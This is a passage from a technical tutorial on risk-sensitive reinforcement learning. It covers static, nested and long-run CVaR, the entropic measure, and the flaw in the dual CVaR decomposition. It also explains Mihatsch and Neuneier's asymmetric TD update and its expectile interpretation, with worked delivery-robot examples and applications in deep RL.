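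Nested risk, which Mihatsch and Neuneier's algorithm uses, is popular because it is easy to compute. An agent can work backwards from the end of a run, as in ordinary dynamic programming, and needs to know only its current state. But *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) points out that nested risk does not necessarily measure the lower tail of the overall return, which makes the policies harder to interpret.

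The entropic measure avoids the choice if there is no discounting. Because the exponential of a sum is a product,

E[exp(β(r₀ + G′))] = E[ exp(βr₀) · E[exp(βG′) | s₁] ],

where G′ is the return after the first step and s₁ the state reached. The inner expectation is all that the nested calculation needs, so static and nested entropic risk are equal.

### A plan that the robot would later abandon

An example with two deliveries shows a stranger property of static CVaR. Suppose the safe route is closed for the first delivery, so the robot has to cross the yard, where it earns 10 with probability 0.95 and crashes, for a return of −20, with probability 0.05. A crash leaves it in working order, and it can choose either route for the second delivery. It has four possible plans, because its choice of route can depend on whether it crashed the first time.

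| Second route after a clean first run | Second route after a crash | Static CVaR of the total at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 3 |
| safe | fast | 3.25 |
| fast | safe | −10.25 |
| fast | fast | −10 |

Under the best plan, the robot takes the fast route if it has already crashed and the safe route if it has not. After a crash, the run is in the worst tenth whatever happens next. CVaR is the plain average of returns within that tenth, so the robot should then maximise its average return, which is 8.5 on the fast route and 8 on the safe one. If the robot has not yet crashed, a crash would move the run into the worst tenth, so the safe route is better.

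Before the second delivery, the robot faces the same routes and probabilities in both cases, and only its past differs. A policy that maps the current state to an action therefore can't express the best plan.

The plan is also time-inconsistent, meaning that an agent that later applied the same criterion to the rest of the task would choose differently. After a crash, a robot that recalculates CVaR at α = 0.1 for the one remaining delivery gets −5 for the fast route and 8 for the safe route. It therefore takes the safe route, and a robot that always replans like this achieves 3 instead of 3.25. A robot using nested CVaR chooses the safe route from the start and never revises that choice. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a general result that only measures that apply a static measure repeatedly are time-consistent.

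Some methods learn the whole distribution of returns and use it to choose risk-averse actions. The policies they learn are optimal for neither static nor nested risk, according to a 2022 result by Lim and Malik that Muni and colleagues cite.

### Discounting makes the entropic agent bolder over time

With discounting, even the entropic measure depends on more than the state. Its value for the discounted future is

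ρ_β(γG′) = γ · ρ_{γβ}(G′),

by the scaling rule in the previous section. The risk parameter thus shrinks by a factor of γ at every step, and after t steps the agent behaves as if it were βγᵗ.

Suppose the robot makes an endless series of deliveries with β = −0.1 and γ = 0.9. It switches routes at β = −0.0195, so it takes the safe route for the first sixteen deliveries and the fast route after that, even though nothing in the yard has changed. *Risk-Sensitive, Minimax, and Mixed Risk-Neutral/Minimax Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Coraluppi and Marcus, 1998) states that discounted exponential utility generally has no stationary optimal policy, meaning one that uses the same rule at every step.

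The remedy is milder than for CVaR, because the agent needs only a clock and not a record of its rewards. Coraluppi and Marcus also show that a designer can plan for a long enough finite run and use any fixed policy afterwards, with as small a loss as desired. Alternatively, the designer can move the discount factor outside the risk calculation:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · (1/β) log E[exp(βV(s′))] }.

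This keeps β constant and restores a stationary policy, which is simpler. But it replaces the original objective with a nested measure, and in general no utility function of the total return would lead to the same policy.

### Adding the running return to the state

For static CVaR, the standard repair is to give the agent the part of its history that matters. It starts from the formula in the previous section that defines CVaR through a trial cut-off z. For a fixed z, the best policy is the one with the smallest average shortfall below z. To find it, the agent adds one number to its state, the target y that it still has to reach. This starts at z and changes after each reward:

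y ← (y − r)/γ.

Dividing by γ expresses the target in the units of the next step. Any target left at the end is the shortfall. The pair (s, y) contains everything relevant about the past, so ordinary dynamic programming works on it. The designer then repeats the calculation for other values of z and keeps the best.

In the two-delivery example, the best cut-off is 18. A clean first run leaves a target of 8, which the safe route meets exactly. A crash leaves a target of 38, which neither route can reach, so the robot takes the route with the higher average.

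*Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) traces enlarging the state in this way to a 1977 paper on expected utility, and Bäuerle and Ott developed it for CVaR in 2011. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) explains why it restores consistency. A static measure depends on the distribution of returns as seen from the start, so to optimise it at a later step, the agent must know how its present action affects that distribution. The running return supplies this information. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) uses a similar enlarged state for static risk measures more generally.

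The main drawback is the number of values y can take. Ten steps with two possible rewards each produce only eleven different totals without discounting, but up to 1,024 with it. In general y is continuous, so even a small problem needs a grid or an approximation. Bäuerle and Ott's version also makes learning harder, as Muni and colleagues explain, because all the feedback comes at the end, when the agent finds out its shortfall, even if the environment provides rewards at every step. This becomes a serious problem in an endless run, where value iteration, which updates every estimate repeatedly until the estimates stop changing, converges to the right answer only if it starts from a narrow class of unbounded functions. If it starts from an ordinary bounded table, every entry converges to zero.

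Some problems don't need the extra number. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) deals with an agent that decides only when to stop, and its whole reward depends on the state and time at which it stops. It accumulates no reward before then, so an optimal rule can depend on the current state and time alone.

### The shortcut through the risk level

The state can also include the past as a risk level. After a crash, the robot should be risk-neutral, which is CVaR at level 1. The other half of the worst tenth of outcomes follows a clean run, so the right level for the second delivery is then 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Pflug and Pichler proved that CVaR can always be decomposed this way for a given policy. If y now stands for the current risk level, it becomes yξ(s′) in the next state s′, where ξ(s′) is the factor by which the imaginary opponent changes the probability of reaching s′. In the example,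 ξ is 10 for the crash and 0.526 for the clean run.

This is called the dual decomposition, because it builds on the description of CVaR as a worst average over reweighted distributions. Its practical attraction is that a risk level always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the running return may have a wide range. Chow and colleagues turned it into a method for finding policies. In terms of returns, their update is

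V(s, y) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · min over ξ of Σ P(s′ | s, a) ξ(s′) V(s′, yξ(s′)) },

where the sum runs over the next states s′, no ξ(s′) exceeds 1/y, and the altered probabilities add up to 1. They stated as theorems that this update has a single solution, that the solution is the best achievable static CVaR, and that the actions attaining the maximum form an optimal policy. One calculation would cover every starting state and every risk level. They handled the continuous y by interpolating between grid points, and tested the method on path planning in a grid with thousands of states. Their other main result, that CVaR also protects against certain errors in the model, doesn't depend on this update.

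Other researchers adopted the method, and some used it in motion planning for automated vehicles. Eight years later, Hau, Delage and colleagues showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that the optimality theorems are false, no matter how fine the grid is.

Their simplest counterexample has one decision. Half of all runs start in a state where the return is always 10. The other half start in a state with a choice between a guaranteed return of 0 and a gamble that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The objective is static CVaR at α = 0.5.

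If the agent always takes the certain 0, every run returns 0, so its CVaR is 0. If it always gambles, the returns are −50 (probability 0.2), 10 (0.5) and 100 (0.3). The worst half of these runs contains all the −50s and some of the 10s, and averages (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0.

Chow and colleagues' update gives 4. To see why, let ζ be the share of the reweighted distribution that the opponent assigns to the state with the choice. In this example, ζ is also the agent's risk level when it reaches that state.

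| ζ | Value if the agent has committed to the gamble | Value if it has committed to the certain 0 | Value if it chooses after seeing ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Lowest over all ζ | −14 | 0 | 4 |

CVaR requires the agent to commit to a policy before the opponent picks the worst ζ. The best value is then 0, the larger of −14 and 0. The update reverses the order, so the agent can respond to ζ. If the opponent puts all the weight on the state with the choice, the agent gambles and gets 40, so the opponent does best to put only 0.6 there. But no real opponent announces ζ, so the agent can't respond to it when it acts, and no policy achieves the update's value of 4.

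The overestimate matters more because the method can also choose the wrong policy. In Hau and colleagues' other CVaR example, which has three actions, the method estimates a CVaR of 100 at α = 0.5 but selects an action whose true CVaR is 0, while another action achieves 50. Raising one of the rewards can make the loss from this choice arbitrarily large.

They suggest that earlier authors missed the error because the decomposition is correct for evaluating a fixed policy and fails only in the search for the best one. Methods that track the running return are unaffected. The decomposition also works for value at risk, where the agent's choice and the split of the risk level are both maximisations, so their order doesn't matter.

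### Why a finer grid or a better algorithm cannot help

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, looked for the cause in how the method evaluates policies. They define the evaluation gap as the value the update assigns to a policy minus the policy's true static CVaR, and prove that this gap is never negative. It is zero for a policy that ignores the risk level, but can be positive when the action depends on that level. A search for the highest value then tends to favour overrated policies.

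In the three-action example, the calculated policy takes action 1 in the state where the agent has a choice if the risk level there is above 0.5, and action 2 otherwise. At a starting level of 0.5, the calculation leaves the level unchanged, so the agent takes action 2 and gets 0. The worst half of its runs are all zeros. To give these zeros their full weight, the opponent would have to raise the risk level in that state to 1. But at level 1 the policy takes action 1, which removes the zeros from the calculation. The update therefore never includes the reweighting that gives the true CVaR. Godbout and Durand prove that a gap appears exactly when every worst-case reweighting involves a contradiction of this kind.

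They then use the same example to rule out a single policy for all risk levels. Action 2 is best for starting levels below 0.375, action 3 from there to 0.6875, and action 1 above that. But when the risk level is calculated correctly for the best policy, it is 0.5 in the state with the choice, whether the starting level is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. One entry in the policy table would therefore need to hold three different actions. A better algorithm can't change this, because the state and risk level together don't contain enough information to determine the best action. Godbout and Durand recommend solving for one starting level at a time.

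A paper or product that cites the 2015 method as an exact way to optimise CVaR therefore needs checking. Its policy may still be good, but the value the method computes is only an upper bound. An evaluator can estimate the true value by running the fixed policy many times from the start and averaging the worst fraction α of the returns.

### Static and long-run methods in 2026

Muni and colleagues return to the running return and remove the drawbacks of Bäuerle and Ott's version. Instead of reporting the shortfall at the end, they reward the agent at each step for reducing it:

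r̃ = max(y, 0) − max(y − r, 0),

where y is again the remaining target. Over a run these rewards add up to the initial target minus the final shortfall (for a positive target), so the best policy doesn't change. In the two-delivery example, the robot has a target of 8 after a clean run. The safe route earns 8. A clean fast run also earns only 8, because anything above the target counts for nothing, and a crash earns −20, so the fast route averages 6.6. With a target of 38 after a crash, the fast route earns its full average of 8.5 and becomes the better choice.

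With this change, value iteration converges from any bounded starting table. One calculation covers all risk levels. This doesn't contradict Godbout and Durand, because the table is indexed by the target z and each risk level starts from its own target. If rewards are never positive, which the designer can ensure by subtracting a constant, rounding y up gives a lower bound on the best CVaR and rounding it down gives an upper bound. The error is at most γ/((1 − γ)α) times the grid spacing. This guarantee is weak for extreme risk levels, since with γ = 0.95 and α = 0.01 the limit is 1,900 times the spacing.

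They also give a version of Q-learning that needs no model. After each observed step, it updates the estimates for every target on the grid, since simple arithmetic gives the effect of a reward on any target. In their test, a robot crossed a grid with a penalty of 1 per move and 10 per crater, and it didn't always move as intended. The grid for y had 5,000 points. As α fell from 1 to 0.01, the robot entered fewer craters and the lower tail of its returns shrank. The Q-learning results mostly matched those from value iteration, except for α between about 0.5 and 0.6, where the best policy changes from a short corridor to a longer detour. The test used lookup tables, so it doesn't show how well the method works with neural networks.

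*Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies CVaR to the cost of a single period once the system has settled into steady operation. This differs from both static and nested risk. If every step costs 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, the long-run CVaR at α = 0.1 is 1 however long the system runs. The measure also ignores whether losses cluster in time, so a machine that fails at random on one day in ten scores the same as one that fails equally often but for weeks at a time.

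Their algorithm learns from one continuous run without a model. It keeps an estimate of the cost level that marks the edge of the tail, a table of Q-values based on that level, and a policy that moves gradually towards the actions with the best Q-values. The policy must change gradually because each new policy changes the distribution of costs, and with it the edge of the tail. The policy is guaranteed to converge to a suitable local optimum only if it comes close enough to that optimum late enough in training. In experiments on machine replacement and energy storage, the method came closer on average to the best CVaR than a 2025 algorithm by Rojas and Lee. Rojas and Lee's theorem guarantees the optimal CVaR but requires balanced updates across states and actions.

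### Choosing what the measure applies to

The choice depends first on who bears the loss. If one party bears the total, as a company does with its yearly account, a static risk measure captures what that party cares about. But when each step can harm someone different, no one bears the total. In the two-delivery example, the static plan sends the robot back through the yard at the faster pace because it has already crashed. This may suit the robot's owner, but the first crash doesn't reduce the harm that a second would do to the people in the yard on the second trip. A limit on each trip's crash probability, or a nested risk measure, is more appropriate for them.

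The choice of period matters because α is a fraction of the outcomes being measured. Planning for the worst tenth of deliveries, of days or of years can lead to different routes. Static risk suits a run with a natural end, such as a course of treatment. Long-run CVaR suits a system that operates indefinitely and whose owner must cover each period's costs as they arise, provided that a cluster of bad periods is no worse than the same number spread out. With nested risk, the same α becomes more severe as runs get longer, so a designer who uses it for convenience should choose the per-step level by simulating whole runs and looking at their lower tail.

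A static plan achieves its calculated value only if the agent keeps to it. The agent must carry its remaining target forward, and nobody may recalculate the plan partway through with the original α. If operators will reassess the risk after every incident, as they probably will after a crash, the designer should use a measure that stays consistent under replanning, either a nested measure or, for runs short enough not to need discounting, the entropic measure.

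## Learning values by overweighting bad surprises: the Mihatsch and Neuneier method

The best-known early way to learn a nested risk measure changes a single line of Q-learning. Neuneier and Mihatsch (1998) proposed it in *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* to fill the gap between ordinary Q-learning, which ignores risk, and Heger's version, which considers only the worst outcome. The existing ways to fill that gap all had drawbacks. Subtracting the variance of the return makes the best action depend on the past. Exponential utility avoids that but, with discounting, needs a policy that changes over time. Adding past returns to the state makes the problem larger, and punishing large losses more heavily in the reward requires prior knowledge of the task.

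Neuneier and Mihatsch wanted an algorithm that learned from experience without a model, left the rewards and the state unchanged, and had one parameter to adjust its focus from the average case to the worst case. They made the agent give more weight to a disappointment than to an equally large pleasant surprise. They published a longer journal article in 2002 with their names in the other order, and most later papers cite the method as Mihatsch and Neuneier's.

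### One changed line

After each step, the agent computes the ordinary temporal-difference error δ, which is positive when the step turned out better than expected and negative when it turned out worse. Before using the error, the agent rescales it:

χ(δ) = (1 − κ · sign(δ)) · δ.

The risk level κ (kappa) lies between −1 and 1. A good surprise shrinks or grows by the factor 1 − κ and a bad one by the factor 1 + κ. At κ = 0.5, good surprises count for half their size and bad ones for one and a half times theirs, so a bad surprise has three times the effect of an equally large good one. A negative κ does the opposite and makes the agent seek risk. The agent then updates its estimate as usual:

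Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · χ(δ).

When a neural network holds the estimates, χ(δ) replaces δ in the update of the network's weights in the same way.

Ordinary Q-learning settles where good and bad errors cancel on average. With the new rule, the rescaled errors have to cancel, which gives a modified optimality equation:

0 = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · χ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ),

where the sum runs over the next states s′. At κ = 0 the equation is the ordinary one.

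For the delivery robot, write Q for the value of the fast route. A clean run (probability 0.95) gives a surprise of 10 − Q, and a crash (probability 0.05) gives one of −20 − Q. The rescaled surprises cancel when

0.95 × (1 − κ) × (10 − Q) = 0.05 × (1 + κ) × (Q + 20),

so

Q = (8.5 − 10.5κ) / (1 − 0.9κ).

The value of the fast route drops below the safe route's 8 at κ = 0.15, so the robot switches to the safe route there. The fast route is worth 5.9 at κ = 0.5 and −5 at κ = 0.9.

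Suppose κ = 0.9, η = 0.1 and the current estimate is −5. A clean run is a good surprise of 15 but raises the estimate by only 0.15, while a crash is a bad surprise of the same size and lowers it by 2.85. With nineteen clean runs per crash, these rises and falls cancel out.

| κ | Weight of a bad surprise relative to a good one | Value of the fast route | Crash rate above which the robot avoids the fast route |
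|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8.5 | 6.7% |
| 0.15 | 1.35 | 8.0 | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 5.9 | 2.3% |
| 0.9 | 19 | −5.0 | 0.37% |
| 0.99 | 199 | −17.4 | 0.04% |

### What the rule estimates

The balance point has a name in statistics, where Newey and Powell introduced it in 1987. The expectile of G is the number e at which weighted surpluses and weighted shortfalls are equal:

τ · E[max(G − e, 0)] = (1 − τ) · E[max(e − G, 0)].

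The level τ lies between 0 and 1, and at τ = 0.5 the expectile is the mean. Comparing the weights with Neuneier and Mihatsch's gives

τ = (1 − κ)/2,

so κ = 0.5 corresponds to the expectile at level 0.25 and κ = 0.9 to the one at 0.05. *Endpoint Replay* (2026) defines the expectile through a weighting function that, at this level, is exactly χ.

Since χ(x) = x − κ|x|, the balance condition also has a form that is easy to interpret:

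e = E[G] − κ · E|G − e|.

The expectile is the mean minus κ times the average distance of the outcomes from the expectile. For the fast route at κ = 0.9, the mean is 8.5 and both outcomes are 15 away from the expectile, which is 8.5 − 0.9 × 15 = −5. Because this distance has the same units as the return, multiplying every reward by ten leaves the robot's choice unchanged, whereas it can change the choice under the entropic measure. The expectile also avoids the absurd results that a variance penalty can produce, such as a negative value for an even-odds gamble between 0 and 10. The expectile of that gamble is 5(1 − κ), which is never below zero.

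For κ of 0 or more, the expectile that Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule estimates satisfies all four coherence axioms. It is also *elicitable*, which means that it is the number that minimises some average loss. For the expectile, this loss is the squared error with weight τ on surpluses and 1 − τ on shortfalls. The agent can therefore learn from one transition at a time, moving its estimate a little in the direction that reduces the loss on that transition. These steps are in the right direction on average, so the agent never has to estimate the distribution of outcomes. Luo and Delage (2026) note in *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* that expectiles are the only coherent risk measures that are elicitable.

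Other risk measures need more complicated methods. For a general risk measure, *Risk-Averse Control of Markov Systems with Value Function Learning* (2023) points out that computing the temporal difference would mean considering every possible transition from the current state, so it uses random estimates instead, for example from two sampled transitions at a time. For CVaR, Luo and Delage have the agent learn two numbers for each state and action, the edge of the tail and the average beyond it. The first adapts much faster than the second.

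The rule applies the expectile at every step, to the reward plus the value of what follows:

Q(s, a) = expectile of [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ].

As with other nested measures, the result is generally not the expectile of the whole return.

### How fast it learns and what the theorems guarantee

Neuneier and Mihatsch's main lemma compares two tables of Q-values. If the largest difference between them is D, and every entry in both receives one update averaged over the possible next states, the largest difference afterwards is at most

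(1 − η(1 − |κ|)(1 − γ)) · D.

The factor is below 1, so every starting table converges to the same solution. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the factor is 0.99 at κ = 0, and 69 rounds of updates are enough to halve any error. At κ = 0.9 the factor is 0.999, and it takes 693 rounds to guarantee the same reduction, because a cautious agent almost ignores good surprises and so raises low estimates very slowly.

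Neuneier and Mihatsch suggest increasing the step size η to compensate, but the lemma requires η(1 + |κ|) to be at most 1, so η can't exceed about one half as κ approaches 1. The 1998 paper states the lemma for any η below 1, which is too broad. With η and κ both at 0.9, a bad surprise would move the estimate 1.71 times the distance to its target.

The slowness comes from learning in small steps, not from the goal. If an agent knew the transition probabilities and could calculate each expectile exactly, the difference between two tables would shrink by a factor of γ per round at any κ. This follows from two properties that *Endpoint Replay* lists for expectiles at every level: better outcomes never lower the value, and adding a constant to every outcome raises the value by that constant. Both properties hold at risk-seeking levels too, so the 1998 lemma is right to include negative κ, although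 Clavier, Rachelson and colleagues (2024) say in *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning* that the guarantee is lost there.

With lookup tables, Q-learning under the new rule converges with probability one under the same conditions as ordinary Q-learning. Neuneier and Mihatsch extend this result to optimal stopping problems, with values that are linear in a set of features. There is no such guarantee for neural networks.

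At κ = 1, which the theorems exclude, good surprises have no effect and estimates can only fall, as in Heger's algorithm. An estimate that starts below the worst-case value therefore stays below it.

Two further bounds describe the policy for κ between 0 and 1. Both are multiples of the gap between the best achievable average return and the best achievable worst case. The first bound limits how much average return the policy gives up, and its multiplier shrinks to zero as κ goes to 0. The second limits the product of two quantities, the amount by which the policy's worst case falls short of the best achievable one and the probability that a worst-case transition occurs. Its multiplier shrinks to zero as κ goes to 1.

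Because of that probability, the second guarantee is weak when disasters are rare. Likewise, the robot needs a higher κ to switch to the safe route when crashes are rarer. It switches at κ = 0.15 with a crash rate of 5 per cent, at 0.75 with 1 per cent, at 0.97 with 0.1 per cent, and at 0.99997 with one crash in a million, where learning would be extremely slow.

### An artificial stock market

Neuneier and Mihatsch tested the algorithm on an invented stock whose price moves between 1 and 2. The price tends to rise, but the higher it gets, the more likely it is to collapse. At each step the investor holds either cash, which earns nothing, or the stock, which earns the relative change in price. The investor pays a fee, with a fixed and a variable part, to move from cash into the stock. The fee links decisions over time, since without it the investor would only need to predict the next price.

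The agent learned from 2,000 simulated prices. In each trial it drew a price and a current holding at random, then updated its table. The risk-neutral policy bought the stock over a wide range of prices. At κ = 0.3 the policy changed only for an investor who held cash and would have to pay the fee, and at 0.5 it became more cautious. At 0.8 it also changed for an investor who already owned the stock. At 0.9 the agent invested for only five combinations of price and holding, and at κ = 1 it never invested, because the price can always fall. Neuneier and Mihatsch take this as confirmation that the worst-case criterion is useless for many tasks.

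They then picked a starting point from which a collapse was likely and simulated 10,000 runs for each policy, with κ = 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The more cautious policies had fewer and smaller losses, while the distribution of gains hardly changed. Neuneier and Mihatsch contrast this with utility functions that penalise variance.

The experiment shows that κ works as intended. But the test prices came from the same process as the training prices, so it does not test how the policy would perform if collapses became more common. It also did not compare the method with another risk-averse method, and its starting point favoured caution.

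### Can exponential utility be learned the same way?

Neuneier and Mihatsch chose their rule partly because they believed that no model-free algorithm could exist for exponential utility. Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) explain the difficulty in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. The entropic measure is the logarithm of an average, and the logarithm of a single sample does not equal it on average, so an agent can't simply put one observed outcome into the formula and take a small step towards the result.

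The belief turned out to be too pessimistic. In the same year as the journal version of Mihatsch and Neuneier's method, *Q-learning for risk-sensitive control* (2002) gave a counterpart of Q-learning for risk-sensitive control and proved that it converges. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in another paper called *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, found a general recipe that covers both approaches. They replace χ with any suitable increasing function u and subtract a reference level x₀:

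Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · [ u(δ) − x₀ ].

The estimates settle at a quantity from mathematical finance, the *utility-based shortfall*. It is the largest amount m that one can subtract from every outcome while the average utility stays at or above the reference level:

ρ(G) = max { m : E[u(G − m)] ≥ x₀ }.

If u is a straight line and x₀ = 0, the result is the ordinary average. If u is a line whose slope changes at zero from 1 + κ to 1 − κ, the result is Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule. Setting u(x) = 1 − exp(βx), with β negative and x₀ = 0, gives the entropic measure, because the average of exp(β(G − m)) equals 1 exactly when m is the certain equivalent, so there is no need to compute the logarithm. Shen and colleagues also allow random rewards, whereas the 1998 paper assumed that the state and action determine the reward.

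The exponential version can be unstable in practice. Suppose β = −1, η = 0.1 and the robot's estimate for the fast route is 8. The first crash is a surprise of −28, and exp(28) is about 1.4 trillion, so one update lowers the estimate by more than a hundred billion. Shen and colleagues' convergence theorem rules this out by requiring the slope of u to stay between two positive constants, so they cut off the exponential where it grows too steep. The older rule's kinked line meets this requirement without adjustment for every κ strictly between −1 and 1.

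Delétang and colleagues, who do not discuss Shen's recipe, object that Mihatsch and Neuneier's policies have no formal link to exponential utility. Their own rule replaces the sudden change of weight at zero with a smooth one:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 2η · δ / (1 + exp(−βδ)).

With β negative, the weight rises gradually from near 0 for very good surprises to near 2 for very bad ones. They prove that, if outcomes are normally distributed, the average update is zero exactly at the entropic value. In their test with uniformly distributed outcomes, the estimates settled at the wrong values, though more risk-averse settings still gave lower estimates.

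The error is larger for the kind of gamble that matters most for safety. At β = −0.1, the robot's fast route has an entropic value of 3.3, but the smooth rule settles at about 6.9. The rule's weight never exceeds 2, so the effect of a crash grows in proportion to its size, whereas under exponential utility it grows much faster.

Delétang and colleagues also trained neural-network agents in a grid where a strong wind pushed the agent in a random direction half of the time. Agents gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 point for each step in water. Over 1,000 runs per agent, time in water rose steadily from the most risk-averse agent to the most risk-seeking. The risk-neutral agent had the highest average return. The most risk-averse agent took the longest route and sometimes failed to reach the goal within the 25-step limit.

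A more recent method for exponential utility, published by Jonnalagadda and colleagues in November 2026, learns a model of the environment's dynamics alongside the values. Its update target includes the log-probability this model assigns to the observed transition. Learning the model gives up some of the simplicity that Neuneier and Mihatsch wanted, and any error in the model becomes an error in the values.

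### Fitting the rule to people

Shen and colleagues also used their method to describe human choices. Thirty healthy young adults played a game in which they invested 0, 1, 2 or 3 euros in a stock, three times per round for 80 rounds. The size of each investment determined the next situation. Larger investments led to a path with an average gain of 90 per round, while smaller ones led to a path with an average loss of 9.75 and about half the spread. Seventeen people mostly took the profitable path, six mostly took the losing one, and seven had no clear preference.

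The researchers then looked for the function u that best explained each person's choices. They scored the models on how well they fit the choices, with a penalty for extra parameters, and lower scores were better. Compared with ordinary Q-learning, a model that applied u to the reward scored 23 points lower, and one that applied it to the temporal-difference error scored 500 points lower. People in this game thus reacted much more to whether a result was better or worse than expected than to the result itself.

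The fitted curves differed from Mihatsch and Neuneier's kinked line. For most participants, the curve flattened in both directions, so each additional unit of surprise mattered less. These participants were therefore risk-averse about good surprises and risk-seeking about bad ones, as Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory describes. Shen and colleagues did not report a separate score for the kinked line, so the experiment supports transforming the error but not that particular transformation.

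Brain scans from the same sessions partly supported the model. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, rose and fell with the model's temporal-difference errors. The model's Q-values also correlated with activity in several regions, while Q-values from ordinary Q-learning did not correlate with activity in any region, even at a lenient threshold.

The economics paper *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025) uses the same mechanism to explain why people might value gambles by their expectile. If the brain gives different weights to good and bad prediction errors, the value it learns in the long run is an expectile. The paper cites 2004 evidence that patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, learned more from bad outcomes when off their medication and more from good ones when on it. In the algorithm, the medication's effect corresponds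 to a lower κ.

### Expectiles in deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning estimates values with a neural network, the critic, and usually trains it to minimise squared errors. Switching to the expectile loss takes one line of code, and Clavier and colleagues did this in 2024 with TD3, a standard algorithm. They wanted the agent to be robust to changes in the environment. They also wanted to replace TD3's second critic with some pessimism in the first, an aim that had little to do with risk. TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower value because agents that pick the action with the highest estimate tend to pick actions whose estimates are too high.

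On simulated walking and running tasks, the single pessimistic critic scored higher than the usual pair on four of five robots, with κ chosen separately for each robot from 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. It did slightly worse on the fifth, HalfCheetah, apparently because pessimism was unnecessary there. When the researchers varied the robots' physical properties after training, the pessimistic agent's worst score was higher than TD3's in all fifteen test conditions, though often only slightly. An algorithm trained on varied robots still did better in most of these conditions.

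The physics in these tasks is almost deterministic, so the asymmetric loss probably acted mainly on errors in the critic's own estimates. The method has this side effect because χ weights a negative temporal-difference error the same way whether it came from bad luck or from a wrong earlier estimate. With lookup tables, estimation errors disappear over time, but with a neural network they may never do so.

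Luo and Delage's 2026 method trains a critic with the Mihatsch and Neuneier update, alongside a separate network that chooses actions. It treats only the environment's randomness as risk and takes a plain average over the agent's own random choices, because treating those as risk would discourage a cautious agent from exploring. In two small grid problems with lookup tables, κ = 0.9 worked well. One had a short path through a square with a wildly varying reward, and the other had a path along a cliff where the agent could slip and lose 100 points. The agent learned to take the longer, safer route in both.

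With neural networks, Luo and Delage had to use much milder settings. In a lunar-landing game, they added zero-mean random rewards to the right half of the screen and used κ = 0.4. In a cart-pole balancing task, they made rewards noisy on one side and used κ = 0.2. In both tasks, the agent stayed more on the side without added noise than a risk-neutral agent, and in the landing game the worst fifth of its returns was also better. An earlier expectile method failed to learn to land. The CVaR version was harder to tune and landed slightly less well than the risk-neutral agent.

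Performance fell when they made the agent more risk-averse than this. They suspect that an agent that does not yet know its environment becomes too cautious to explore it. Clavier and colleagues explained the HalfCheetah results similarly. If they are right, values of κ near 1 are allowed in theory but unusable in practice on large problems, and the method cannot handle the rare disasters that require them. Starting with a small κ and raising it during training might help, but neither paper tested that.

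A system that uses an expectile loss also isn't necessarily risk-averse. Implicit Q-learning, a 2021 method for learning from recorded data, has a risk-neutral objective and uses a high expectile to approximate the value of the best action in each state.

### What kappa means and how it compounds

κ can't be read directly as a tail probability, as CVaR's α can. κ = 0.9 corresponds to the expectile at level 0.05, which is not the average over the worst 5 per cent of outcomes. There is also no fixed conversion from κ to α, because the match depends on the crash rate. At the robot's crash rate of 5 per cent, κ = 0.9 gives the fast route the same value as CVaR at α = 0.1, but at a crash rate of 1 per cent the matching α is 0.062.

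Like every coherent measure, the expectile is the lowest average over a set of reweighted distributions, and Clavier and colleagues make the related complaint that its set is hard to interpret. However, their formula for the set has a fairly simple meaning, which is that no outcome may become more than (1 + κ)/(1 − κ) times as likely relative to any other outcome as it was before. This ratio is 3 at κ = 0.5 and 19 at κ = 0.9. For the robot, it multiplies the odds of a crash, which are really 1 to 19, so at κ = 0.9 the robot acts as if crashes and clean runs were equally likely. An event that never happens in training has odds of zero, which stay at zero when multiplied.

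A designer can use the odds of a crash to choose κ. If the robot should avoid the fast route whenever its crash rate is above 1 per cent, κ has to turn the odds at that rate, 1 to 99, into 1 to 14, the odds at which the two routes have the same average. This means multiplying the odds by 7.1, which requires κ = 0.75.

This works for a single decision, but in longer runs the aversion compounds because the rule applies the expectile at every step. Patel, Gupte and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective* where we can calculate the effect. At each step, the agent chooses between a cost with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a steadier cost with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.4. The costs are independent and normally distributed, and γ is 0.9.

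| Steps remaining | κ at which the steadier cost becomes better, expectile of the total | κ at which it becomes better, expectile at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 |

Good and bad luck partly cancel over several steps, so an agent that assesses risk on the total reward needs a higher κ before it accepts a lower average reward for the steadier option. An agent using Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule switches to the steadier option at the same κ however many steps remain.

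Patel and colleagues avoid the problem by training on the expectile of the total cost. Their algorithm runs the policy many times, finds the expectile of the total costs by a simple numerical search, and adjusts the policy to improve that expectile. In simulated robot tasks, this gave better average rewards and lower variance than risk-neutral, CVaR and mean-variance training. However, the agent must finish whole runs before it can learn, whereas Mihatsch and Neuneier's agent learns from every step.

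## Training a policy on its worst outcomes

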